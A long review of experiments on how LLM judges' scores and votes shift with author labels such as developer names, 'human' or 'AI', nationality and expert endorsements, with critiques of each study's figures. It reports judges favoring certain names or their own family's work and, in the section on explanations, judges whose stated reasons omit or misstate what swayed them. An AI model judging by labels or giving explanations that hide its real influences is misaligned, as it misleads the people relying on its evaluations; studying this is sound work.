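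Parikh studied three open models to find the training stage at which brand preferences change. In all three, the main change came with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. DPO raised the probability of picking the brand that the 102 models favored, over the one they merely named, by 11 to 24 percentage points, though in one of the three models the answers it produced changed only at the next stage. The training pairs hardly mentioned these brands. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs for requests for a recommendation and found only three in which the better answer named the favored brand.

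Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the judge models that decide which answer in each pair is better. GPT-4o had rated the answers for Tulu 3, and DPO moved Tulu 3 about 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14) toward the brands that GPT-4o recommends. The evidence is modest, partly because Parikh had to query a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. If the explanation is right, LLM judges could pass on a ranking of AI developers to models trained on their judgments, even if the training pairs rarely name a developer. Models might then agree because they had the same judges, and shared web text would explain less of the agreement than Khan and colleagues suggest.

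Song and colleagues used DPO to give models a preference between invented shops. They put the names of paired shops on products and trained three models on 5,000 choices in which the better product carried one particular shop's name 80% of the time. Afterwards, when two products were equally good, the models chose that shop's product 70 to 75% of the time, up from about half. If the name had been on the better product only 20% of the time in training, they chose it in about a quarter of cases. The models kept using the name as a clue to quality when it no longer helped. Models could learn to rank AI developers in the same way if they trained on comparisons that named the author of each answer.

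The link between training text and models' judgments of AI developers is still an inference. None of these experiments changed what a model read about an AI company and then measured its attitude to that company. None tracked such an attitude through the later stages of training, or tested whether a model that had acquired one would grade identical work differently under the company's name. Parikh's averages for each training stage cover 26 kinds of product, and AI assistants are only one of them.

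Researchers could test part of this with little compute on open models such as Tulu 3. They could swap developers' names on the same piece of work, run the test on the model saved after each stage of training, and see when the label effect appears. Tracing the effect to particular documents would require pretraining a model again with the text about one developer removed or altered, which would take a great deal of compute for a model as large as those people use as judges.

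## Experiments with labels that say human, expert, AI or a nationality

Many experiments on source labels name a kind of author, such as "a human expert", "an AI" or "a person from China", instead of a developer. They cannot show how judges rank AI companies, but they do show how much a few words about authorship can change a judgment. They also show how much less favorably judges rate work labeled as AI-made, which is relevant because a developer's name implies that an AI made the work.

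### Nationality and expected opinions

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, collected 192,000 ratings from OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model wrote 50 short statements of opinion on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates, climate policy and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements, from 0 to 100%, under ten conditions. The prompt gave no source in one condition, and in the others it attributed the statement to a person, a person from the United States, France or China, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

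The preprint *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that average agreement with statements without a source was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. The main exception was the topic of Taiwan, on which DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok's statements was only 56%.

When the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China", all four models agreed with them less. The drop was largest for DeepSeek, the only Chinese model of the four, at 6.2 percentage points across all topics. On the three topics in international politics, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok, 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.2 points on the war in Ukraine and rose by 1.2 on the war in Gaza. Since each topic had the same number of statements, DeepSeek's agreement on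 the third topic, Taiwan, must have fallen by about 51 points. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* mentions a fall of up to 75 percent on Taiwan, which may refer to only some of the statements.

Germani and Spitale argue that nationality labels change the models' ratings because the models work out what view to expect from someone of that nationality and then judge the statement from that point of view. The models' explanations suggest the same. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement in favor of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", and its explanation was that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok's agreement with a call for universal, publicly funded healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author came from the United States, on the grounds that the proposal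 didn't match the American system. The pattern across topics mostly supports Germani and Spitale's argument, because a general distrust of Chinese authors should have lowered agreement on environmental topics too, and they saw no such drop there.

This makes the result less relevant to Chinese AI developers. The models were rating their agreement with an opinion, and a code patch or a proof can't depart from a national position the way an opinion can. A Chinese developer's name could still count against an answer on a politically sensitive subject. Grok agreed less with its own statements on international politics when the prompt said DeepSeek had written them. But the labels for models also gave their country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", so the company, the country or both could have caused the drop. Researchers could separate the two by using only the developer's name in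 one condition and "a language model from China" in another, preferably testing code as well as politics.

### The penalty for AI authorship

In the same experiment, attributing a statement to an unspecified language model changed agreement very little. Compared with no source, it lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok, and raised it by 0.6 for o3-mini. Attributing the statement to "a person" also lowered agreement slightly for the first three models and raised it by 0.67 for o3-mini, so part of this small effect seems to come from having any label at all.

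The penalty can be much larger when a judge has to choose between two texts. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. Judges saw 30 of the exercises, in Barbara Wright's English translation, each paired with GPT-4's attempt at the same style, and chose the passage that matched the style better. The passages had no labels, correct labels or reversed labels. In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by all 14 of them, again paired with Queneau's. The table shows how often the judges chose the AI's passage.

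| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 models (second study) | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

Haverals and Martin define the bias as the gap between the last two columns, which is 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for the models in the first study. All 13 models showed a stronger bias than the average for people. This is the right measure for showing that labels matter, but it combines two changes, because reversing the labels removes the AI label from one passage and puts it on the other. Someone deciding whether to disclose authorship would care more about the first two columns, which show that the AI's passage lost 19.6 points among the 13 models when the labels were correct.

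The original labels, "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" and "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", also named a specific AI brand and a famous author. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "an award-winning AI" and "a human". The bias was about as large with both new pairs, so it doesn't depend on Queneau's fame or on what the judges had learned about GPT-4.

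In the second study, the correct labels named the model that wrote each passage, and the bias ranged from −6.7 to +70 points depending on the judge and the writer. These differences may not reflect the writers' reputations, because the passages differed as well as the names. Chance also probably explains much of the spread, since each combination of judge and writer had only about 30 comparisons per condition.

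Literary style is an extreme case because it has no agreed standard, but Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, also found a penalty for the AI label on health information. They used 150 health questions, each with one answer by a health professional and one by GPT-4o, and labelled the answers as human or AI work regardless of who had written them. Forty people each rated their trust in 12 answers, and the average was 3.80 out of 5 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. Eight LLM judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also gave higher ratings under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

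Yet both people and models gave GPT-4o's answers higher trust ratings than the professionals' answers, regardless of the label. People's ratings averaged 3.85 for GPT-4o and 3.62 for the professionals. If the judges' prior had matched their own assessments of the text, the AI label should have raised their trust. The study measured only trust, so it doesn't prove that the prior was wrong about accuracy.

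Sun and colleagues also gave the models a placebo label, "[TAG]", in place of the author. Ratings under this label were closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label. The difference between the two real labels therefore seems to come mainly from a penalty for AI, with only a small bonus for humans.

### Explanations that leave out the label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users can tell from a judge's explanation that a label swayed its choice. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3-235B, compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. Each pair was followed by a sentence about each text's author, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." The researchers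 then swapped the labels and recorded how much more often the judge chose the first text when that text had the more favored label.

On ELI5, GPT-4o favored experts over unknown sources by 18 points, humans over unknown sources by 7, humans over language models by 6, and language models over unknown sources by 4. *The Silent Judge*, an earlier paper, found the same order with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Labels mattered more for stories, where the preference for humans over language models ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3 27B.

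Marioriyad and colleagues call this measure a verdict shift rate, but it counts only the net change. If swapping the labels moved 20 verdicts toward the human label and 14 away from it, the rate would be 6 points even though 34 verdicts had changed. The rate would also be 6 points if only six verdicts had changed, which is weak evidence on 100 pairs. The shifts on stories are more convincing because they are larger and all favored humans.

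Uninformative labels can thus have quite different effects. The judges ranked "unknown source" last, whereas "[TAG]" in the health study did little harm.

Each judge mentioned whether a human or a language model had written the text in at most 2% of its explanations, and usually in none. Other labels had even larger effects that went unmentioned. For example, Claude 3 Haiku favored stories dated 2025 over stories dated 1950 by 71 points and never mentioned the date.

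When a model mentions a label in its explanation, that isn't good evidence that the label influenced its choice either. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on ELI5, although swapping the ethnicity labels changed its choices by only 3 points. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found that a newer model, GPT-5 mini, both omitted real influences and reported false ones. It credited a user's suggestion 71% of the time when the suggestion had influenced its answer and 65% of the time when the suggestion had made no difference, so its statements were almost useless for telling the two situations apart.

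Explanations can also change to fit the label. One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". GPT-4's version used the letter nine times. The models in the first study chose it in 29% of comparisons under correct labels and 64% when it was labeled as human-written, and GPT-4o mini praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often under the human label (18%) than under the correct one (39%). Models process text in tokens and have trouble with individual letters, so the rule may have been harder for them to check than for people, and the label may have influenced them more as a result.

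The second study produced 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same judge model discussed the same two passages under correct and reversed labels. The judge changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. Haverals and Martin had language models classify the arguments, then looked at pairs in which the judge used the same kind of argument both times. When the argument was about whether a passage followed the rules of its style, the judge used it in favor of a different passage in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. These switches nearly always favored the passage labeled human. The judges wrote their explanations after choosing, so these results show how they justified their choices but may not show how they made them.

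### What attention to a label can show

Sun and colleagues measured *attention weights* in the last layer of six open models as each model produced its rating. An attention weight determines how much a layer draws on an earlier token when it updates its representation of the current one. On average, tokens in the label had higher weights than tokens in the answer, and the difference was greater when the label said "human" than when it said "AI".

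They also tracked people's eyes and found a similar pattern. Participants looked at the label more often when it said "human" and at the answer more often when it said "AI", as if the AI label had made them check the text more carefully. The models' ratings were also less certain under the AI label, with probabilities spread more evenly over the five possible scores.

The attention figures are easy to overinterpret. They are averages per token, and a label is short. If a label has 10 tokens, an answer has 300, and each label token gets three times as much attention as each answer token, the label receives only 9% of the total attention to both. A large weight also has little effect if the information it multiplies, vᵢ, is irrelevant to the rating. Earlier layers may also have copied information from the label into the answer's tokens, and a measurement in the last layer would then count attention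 to that information as attention to the answer.

The placebo label "[TAG]" often drew more attention than either real label, although it gave no information about the author and left trust close to its level under the human label. Attention evidently doesn't measure how much a label changes the verdict. Sun and colleagues describe their internal measurements as correlates that do not establish a causal explanation.

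Swapping the labels showed that they caused the change in ratings, but not how. Finding out how requires changing something inside the model. One method is *activation patching*, in which the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in the label, copies the internal state at the label's position from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of patch to compare the same claim from a "verified expert source" and from a user, with separate controls for wording and position. The same technique could test whether two developers' names affect a verdict through what the model represents about each company.

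### Deference to experts who are wrong

Other experiments label the source of an earlier answer and test whether the model goes along with it. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models questions on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment, along with earlier responses attributed to friends, human experts or other language models. They varied the size of the group and whether it was right. The models conformed significantly more to the experts, including when the experts were wrong, and revised their own answers toward experts more readily than toward other language models.

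The effect also grows with the expert's rank. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) attached endorsements to answers in mathematics, law and medicine, using endorsers of different ranks, such as medical students and board-certified physicians. Correct endorsements helped more as the endorser's rank rose. Wrong endorsements from high-ranking sources changed more answers and made the models more confident in their errors. Models that reason at length before answering were about as susceptible as the others. Mathematics was the most affected subject, which is surprising because its answers are in principle the easiest to verify, though the problems can still be hard for a model to solve.

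Some of this deference is reasonable, since experts are usually right, but it is concerning that models defer even when the expert gives no argument. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) added only a statement that some source had selected a particular wrong option. Attributing the choice to an expert pulled every tested model toward that option more strongly than attributing it to any other source. Filler text of similar length did far less damage, so the extra words alone can't explain the result. The cleanest comparison is between the expert and a majority of people, because both prompts said the source "chose" the option. The prompt about a student said "guessed", which might have weakened its effect regardless of the source.

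A label that changes how models rate a text may not change the answers they give. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, models rated the same text about 0.10 points more reliable on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to them instead of to another source. But when given a wrong answer to correct, they corrected it every time under both labels. The errors may have been too easy for a small difference in trust to matter.

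### What carries over to developers' names

A developer's name marks work as AI-made and identifies the company behind the AI. The general penalty on AI-made work should affect all developers about equally, so it should mostly cancel out when a judge compares two answers that both carry model names. It would matter when AI work competes with human work, or when only one of two answers has a label. In experiments that score work under a single developer's name, the placebo contrast described earlier removes the penalty if the placebo also names an AI.

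It is harder to predict whether judges also distinguish between developers. They respond to degrees of status, preferring experts to other people and physicians to students, so they might also prefer a leading AI company to an obscure one. But almost everyone agrees on those differences in status, while opinions about the leading AI companies are divided. Some labels have almost no effect. When Marioriyad and colleagues labelled authors as male or female, the net shift was never more than 6 points and had no consistent direction. Switching between the names of two admired developers could likewise have much less effect than switching between "expert" and "unknown".

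The size of the AI penalty may also have changed. Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025 and learned about AI from text that described weaker systems. A judge with a later knowledge cutoff may rate AI-made work more favorably, at least in subjects where AI has improved the most. The finding about explanations is probably safer to apply to company names, since judges that seldom mention "human" or "expert" when those labels sway them may also fail to mention a company's name.

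## Experiments that swap developers' names on the same text

Researchers began testing in 2023 whether judges respond to models' names. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) called the effect of recognizable names on judges *compassion fade*. They borrowed the term from psychology, where it has only a loosely related meaning: people's empathy declines as the number of identifiable individuals grows.

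Koo and colleagues had 16 models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and Vicuna, answer 50 questions and then compare one another's answers in pairs. The researchers labeled the answers "System Star" and "System Square" in one condition and used the models' real names in another. They presented every pair in both orders and counted how often a judge chose the first answer both times or the last answer both times, following position instead of content. GPT-4 did this with 23% of pairs under aliases and 79% under real names, while random choices would give about 49%. From such differences, Koo and colleagues concluded that real names strongly influence every judge.

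The result is poor evidence of a reputation prior, however. A judge that trusted a famous name would choose it wherever it appeared, so its choices would follow position less often, but GPT-4's followed position more often. The names seem to have disrupted GPT-4's judgment without making it favor any one of them. Koo and colleagues also acknowledged that random names might have had a similar effect.

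Ye and colleagues ran their own version in 2024 with six judges and 439 pairs of answers. Each judge kept between 83.5 and 87.7% of its verdicts when the names appeared. But the judges also changed some verdicts when they received exactly the same prompt twice, keeping 85.6 to 92.5%. The difference was largest for GPT-4o, which changed its verdict 5.7 percentage points more often when names appeared than when the prompt was repeated. GPT-4 Turbo showed no difference.

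In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff repeated the test on seven judges, including five models from 2026. They put a strong model's name, such as GPT-5.6, on the worse answer and a weak model's name, such as Llama 2 7B, on the better one. They called a judge biased only if the names clearly changed over 5 more verdicts in 100 than repetition alone did. None of the five 2026 judges, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, met that standard. This doesn't show that judges have improved, because none of Ye and colleagues' judges would have met it either. With 439 pairs, a difference of 5.7 points isn't clearly above 5.

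A bias is hard to find with this test because the prompt tells the judge to ignore the assistants' names, and the famous name has to outweigh a real difference in quality. Even so, the famous name swayed several of the eight *typed decision models* that Lukassen and colleagues tested. These models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and most are language models that a developer has retrained for this purpose.

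### Thirty blog posts under every name

Compassion fade tests can show that names matter, but not which developers' names help or hurt. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. Each model then voted for the best post under each title and rated all 30 posts from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

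The judges evaluated the posts under four conditions: no labels, true labels and two sets of false labels. In the first false set, ChatGPT's posts carried Gemini's name, Gemini's posts carried Claude's, and Claude's posts carried ChatGPT's. The second set rotated the names the other way. Across the three labeled conditions, each model's posts appeared once under each name. Averaging a name's votes over the three models' posts therefore isolates the effect of the name, and averaging a model's votes over the three names isolates the effect of its writing.

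The table gives the percentage of votes from the two judges for which the paper's figures are complete. Some entries come from subtraction, since the three shares in each condition add up to 100%.

| Judge | Author of the posts | No label | Labeled ChatGPT | Labeled Claude | Labeled Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | ChatGPT | 43 | 40 | 56 | 21 |
| Claude | Claude | 47 | 54 | 60 | 18 |
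| Claude | Gemini | 10 | 26 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemini | ChatGPT | 45 | 31 | 61 | 19 |
| Gemini | Claude | 43 | 51 | 58 | 19 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 12 | 21 | 29 | 11 |

If names made no difference, each name would average 33%. With Claude as the judge, Claude's name averaged 47%, ChatGPT's 40% and Gemini's 13%. With Gemini as the judge, the averages were 49%, 34% and 16% respectively. The figures for ChatGPT as the judge are less complete, but they imply averages of about 46%, 38% and 16%. All three judges ranked the names in the same order, and Gemini ranked its own name last. If the judges' preferences were unrelated, all three would agree on the order one time in 36.

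The gain from Claude's name is harder to measure than the loss from Gemini's. Each judge had only three posts to choose from, so any vote that Gemini's name lost went to one of the other two. With Claude as the judge, Claude's name did 7 points better than ChatGPT's, and ChatGPT's did 27 points better than Gemini's. With Gemini as the judge, those gaps were 15 and 18 points.

In the table, one pair of entries is uncertain for each of two judges, Gemini and Claude. Under the first set of false labels, the largest share of votes was 51% with Gemini as the judge and 54% with Claude. Saraf and colleagues say in one passage that these votes went to posts Claude wrote, and in another that they went to posts Gemini wrote that were labeled as Claude's. The table assigns them to the posts Claude wrote, because ChatGPT as the judge gave those posts 53% under the same labels. Assigning them to the posts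 labeled as Claude's would raise the average for Claude's name to 57% with both judges and leave the order of the names unchanged.

The uncertainty affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that names mattered more than the quality of the text. According to the table, the best and worst names were 34 points apart with Claude as the judge, and the best and worst writers were 27 points apart. With Gemini as the judge, the gaps were 33 and 22 points. Names therefore mattered somewhat more than writing. On the other reading, names mattered far more, with gaps of 44 and 40 points between names and only 12 and 9 between writers.

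Some of the paper's other conclusions fit its figures poorly. Saraf and colleagues report that Gemini's votes for its own posts collapsed once it was shown the true labels. They give the share of votes it gave its own posts without labels as 45.3% in one passage and 12.0% in another. The second figure must be right, because the three shares then add up to 100% if 45.3% is the share Gemini gave ChatGPT's posts. Gemini's share for its own posts therefore fell only from 12.0% to 11.3%. The other two judges, by contrast, nearly stopped choosing Gemini's posts when shown who had written them.

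Saraf and colleagues also write that true labels intensified Claude's preference for itself. The share of votes Claude gave its own posts rose by 13 points, but the share Gemini gave Claude's posts rose by 15 and the share ChatGPT gave them rose by about 11. If all three judges associated Claude's name with good writing, that would explain the increases without any favoritism on Claude's part. The paper also says that under the first false labels, the judges consistently favored posts they believed to be their own, but Gemini gave only 19% of its votes to the posts under its own name.

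The headline figure of 50 points is the largest shift in votes, but it depends on the other reading of the uncertain entries. Shifts of about 41 points are well supported. For example, Gemini gave ChatGPT's posts 19% of its votes when they carried Gemini's name and 61% when they carried Claude's. Ratings changed much less, by at most 12 percentage points (1.2 points on the ten-point scale). Informativeness ratings changed the most, and conciseness ratings hardly changed.

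The study used only ten titles, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. A share such as 46.7% can't come from ten votes, so the judges must have voted more than once on each title. Repeated votes on the same three posts give little evidence of how the judges would treat other posts. Saraf and colleagues do not mention varying the order of the posts. A fixed order could have favored one model's posts, but not one name over another, since every name appeared on every model's posts. Saraf and colleagues published the study in August 2025, and the models are old by now.

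### One document under six filenames

Popov published a test of newer judges in November 2026, with a design that differs from Saraf and colleagues' in almost every respect. The test used four documents that Popov had written without help from a language model: an article on junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an answer to an economics exam question, and a section of a popular book. None had been online. Popov chose them partly because they were not very good, which left the judges room to raise the score. The judges were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each scored every document 152 times under each of six filenames, for 10,944 scores in all.

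Popov registered the comparisons in advance. They contrast groups of filenames, such as the judge's own developer against its two rivals. Rearranging them gives the average change from the score under the plain filename, `Document.md`:

| Judge | Own developer's product | Rivals' products (average) | "Sergey" | "Chen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.18 | +0.28 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
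| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.13 | −0.18 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

These effects are small on a ten-point scale, but the judges used only part of the scale. For instance, all of Sol's scores fell between 4.6 and 6.5.

Sonnet gave higher scores when the filename contained any name. The three AI names raised its score by 0.25 on average, the same amount as "Sergey", so the table doesn't support Popov's conclusion that Sonnet prefers documents with an AI's name to documents with a person's name. The registered comparison compared the AI names with the average of "Sergey" and the plain filename, and the plain filename's low scores produced the apparent preference. Sol and Argon gave higher scores under people's names and lower scores under AI names, in line with the penalty for AI authorship in earlier experiments.

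Popov's comparisons combine each judge's two rivals, so they can't show whether the judges rank the three developers in the same order. But they are evidence against the order that Saraf and colleagues found, in which judges favored Claude's name and disliked Gemini's. If that order still held, Sonnet should have scored text higher under its own developer's name than under the rivals' names, and Argon should have scored it lower under its own. Instead, Sonnet scored text 0.10 lower under its own developer's name, and Argon scored it 0.05 higher. The earlier order could still hold if Sonnet is also biased against its own developer and Argon in favor of its own, but nothing in this experiment specifically supports that explanation.

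The averages also hide large differences between documents. This table shows how much higher each judge scored a document under its own developer's name than under the rivals' names.

| Judge | Teaching assignment | Book section | Chess article | Exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.03 | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.09 | −0.56 | −0.49 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.05 |

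Sonnet's average of −0.10 describes only one of these documents well, the assignment. Popov gives it a standard error of 0.02, which reflects how much the scores would vary if Sonnet judged the same four documents again. For new documents, the variation between documents matters more and implies a standard error of about 0.30, so the average could easily be zero. Argon's preference for its own developer's name is much smaller than Sonnet's swings, but it is more credible because it is nearly the same for every document.

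The scores are coarse, and three values (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) made up 76% of Sonnet's replies. A name that raises Sonnet's average by 0.2 does so by making one of the higher values more likely, and many calls would return the same score with or without the name.

### Ninety texts written by the judges' own families

Four documents were too few to tell whether the differences between them were a quirk, so Popov ran a second study with 90 texts. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote texts from 30 briefs, ten in each of three genres: academic texts, general essays and reports. Popov added two filenames, one with `_v2` and one with the name Catherine. The same three judges scored each text 12 times under each of the eight filenames, for a total of 25,920 scores.

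All three judges gave lower scores under AI names than under people's names, by 0.11 points for Sol, 0.12 for Sonnet and 0.13 for Argon. The penalty was consistent across subjects, appearing on all 30 briefs for Sol and Argon and on 26 of 30 for Sonnet. Sonnet had shown no such penalty on Popov's own writing.

The study also measured how judges score their own family's writing when the filename doesn't name a developer. Popov predicted each text's score from how strictly the judge scored other families and how well the writer did with other judges. Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points above the prediction and Argon 0.55 above, while Sonnet scored its own family's 0.28 below. Adding names had little further effect. When judging texts their own family had written, Sol gave scores 0.02 points higher under the correct name than under rivals' names, and Argon gave scores 0.16 higher.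 Sonnet's difference, also 0.02, was not statistically significant.

Popov then divided the label effects into a persistent part, which a name has on every text, and a part specific to each text. In the first study, the persistent part made up 57% of their combined variance for Sol, 19% for Sonnet and 62% for Argon. In the second, the shares were 64%, 18% and 63%. The close match is reassuring because the first study used only four documents, which left its shares very uncertain (Sonnet's could have been anywhere from 10 to 88%). For Sonnet, more than four fifths of the variation that names cause depends on the text, so a correction that subtracts a fixed amount for each name would miss most of it. The labels included people's names and `_v2` as well as developers, so the persistent part doesn't measure developers' reputations alone.

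The way the judge receives the file seems to matter too. In the first study, the filename was part of the prompt, and Sonnet gave the exam answer 3.56 under the plain filename and 4.25 under Claude's name. Popov then gave Sonnet the same document through Anthropic's software, where a Claude Opus model started copies of Sonnet and passed them the text. The scores were 5.57 and 5.58, so the name had almost no effect. When the copies opened uploaded files instead, the plain file scored 4.77 and the one with Claude's name scored 4.49. This check covers only one judge and one document, but the name's effect differed widely between setups. Its effect in a bare prompt may be a poor guide to its effect in a coding agent or a refereeing tool, which adds its own instructions around the text.

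### Why the effects differ so much in size

Saraf and colleagues found shifts of tens of percentage points in votes, while most of Popov's average effects are 1 or 2% of the scale. Much of this gap may arise because votes record a choice between texts, while Popov measured scores. Sol's repeated scores for one document under one filename had a standard deviation of about 0.15. If a judge with that much random variation scored two equally good texts once each and chose the higher, and one developer's name added 0.1 points more than the other's, the text with the favored name would win about 68% of the time. Swapping the names would cut that text's share to 32%, a shift of 36 points from a preference equal to 1% of the scale. If one text were better by half a point, the same swap would move its share only from over 99% to 97%.

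Saraf and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. Without labels, the judges split their votes almost evenly between ChatGPT's posts and Claude's, and the best-supported large shifts were in votes for those posts. One author also read the posts and found them hard to rank. In the compassion fade tests, the two answers usually differed more in quality, and the names had little effect. Lukassen and colleagues likewise found that most of their prompt changes mainly reversed verdicts that the typed decision models were unsure of.

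Saraf and colleagues' ratings are closer to Popov's scores, but they still shifted by up to 1.2 points, compared with average effects of 0.02 to 0.28 in Popov's first study. Part of this gap comes from comparing a maximum with an average. Popov's largest difference between two filenames on a single document was 0.39 points for Sol, 0.68 for Argon and 0.85 for Sonnet. Saraf and colleagues' maximum also probably overstates the true effect, because it is the largest of many noisy averages, each over only ten titles.

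The origin of the texts explains less than one might expect. A developer's name is more believable on text that a model wrote, and Argon's preference for its own developer's name was larger on texts from its own model family (0.16) than on Popov's writing (0.05). But for Sol and Argon, the penalty for AI names was no larger on the 90 model-written texts than on the four human-written ones, and no effect in the second study was close to 1.2 points.

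Newer judges may also be less sensitive to names, or the reputations may have changed. A judge from late 2026 has probably read about much stronger Gemini models than the judges of 2025 had. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on recent models. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered doctors' questions and then ranked all eight answers to each one. Without names, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. Showing the true names for 200 of the questions reduced that gap by only 0.09 positions. This rules out a large change in how much judges favor their own answers compared with other judges, but it is weak evidence about reputation, because the gap would stay the same if every judge, including Claude, moved Claude's answers up two places on seeing the name.

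Experiments that change one thing at a time could distinguish between these explanations. For example, current judges could vote on Saraf and colleagues' posts and then score them one by one under the same names. Running the same experiment with hundreds of titles instead of ten would show whether the order of the names stays the same.

### Where the preferences could come from

Saraf and colleagues suggest that judges learned to associate Claude's name with prestige from their training data or from the later training that shapes their behavior. Neither their experiment nor Popov's can separate these explanations, because both used only finished models. The agreement among the three judges in 2025 could come from similar web text or from judge models that rated answers during later training. Parikh suspects such models of passing on brand preferences.

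The low votes for Gemini's name may reflect a belief that was accurate by the judges' own standards. Without any labels, the judges gave Gemini's posts only about 7 to 12% of their votes, so a judge that expected weaker posts from a Gemini model would have been right about these posts on average. ChatGPT-4o could hardly have learned this about Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, because its training text ended before that model existed. Any reputation it applied must have been based on earlier models or on Google.

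Neither study included an invented AI model as a placebo label, so neither can show how much of the effect any unfamiliar name would have had. Even irrelevant labels can have large effects. Tapwal and colleagues put such labels on pairs of summaries from the same model, and the verdicts of three of their five small judge models shifted towards one side by 42 to 49 percentage points. An effect like this could explain some of the movement in Popov's scores, but it would not by itself explain why Saraf and colleagues' judges agreed on the order of three names.

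Popov's document-specific effects might arise because a developer's reputation depends on the subject, just as models trust journals more in their own field. Or a small change in the prompt might shift the score regardless of what the name means. The first explanation predicts that judges who read similar text will agree on which documents a name helps. They did not agree on the book section, where AI names lowered the scores from Sol and Argon by 0.23 and 0.35 points and raised those from Sonnet by 0.23, relative to the average of the plain filename and "Sergey". Four documents can't settle the question, but comparing the judges on each of the second study's 90 texts, for each developer's name, could help.

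A real developer's name also labels the work as one judge's own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoids this by naming no model. Both Saraf and colleagues and Popov used only three judges, one from each of the three companies named, so neither study could show how the names affect a judge from another company.

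## Telling reputation apart from favouring oneself or one's own company

When Claude scores a text higher because it carries Claude's name, the cause may be a reputation prior, self-preference or own-company bias. Swapping real names can't easily separate these explanations, because the name "Claude" carries a reputation and a link to a company, and also labels the work as the judge's own.

Researchers have tried to separate the effect of reputation from judges' bias towards themselves or their own company by removing model names from the labels, giving judges false identities, and asking everyday questions that mention the judge's maker in passing.

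### Labels that name no model

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, from August 2026, removes the writing as well as the names. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed pool of 200. Every element was a ready-made sentence about an event, a character, a setting or a style, so the selections contained none of the models' own wording. The models' choices still differed enough that a simple program, which compared each selection with the ones most like it, identified the chooser 51% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

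The same ten models then scored all 300 selections three times each, without labels. They rated each selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much its elements depended on one another, and whether they added up to a story worth telling. Seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7, while Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower.

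These gaps aren't yet evidence of self-preference, because nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high scores. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model:

score = β₀ + β·(own selection) + judge + selector + selection

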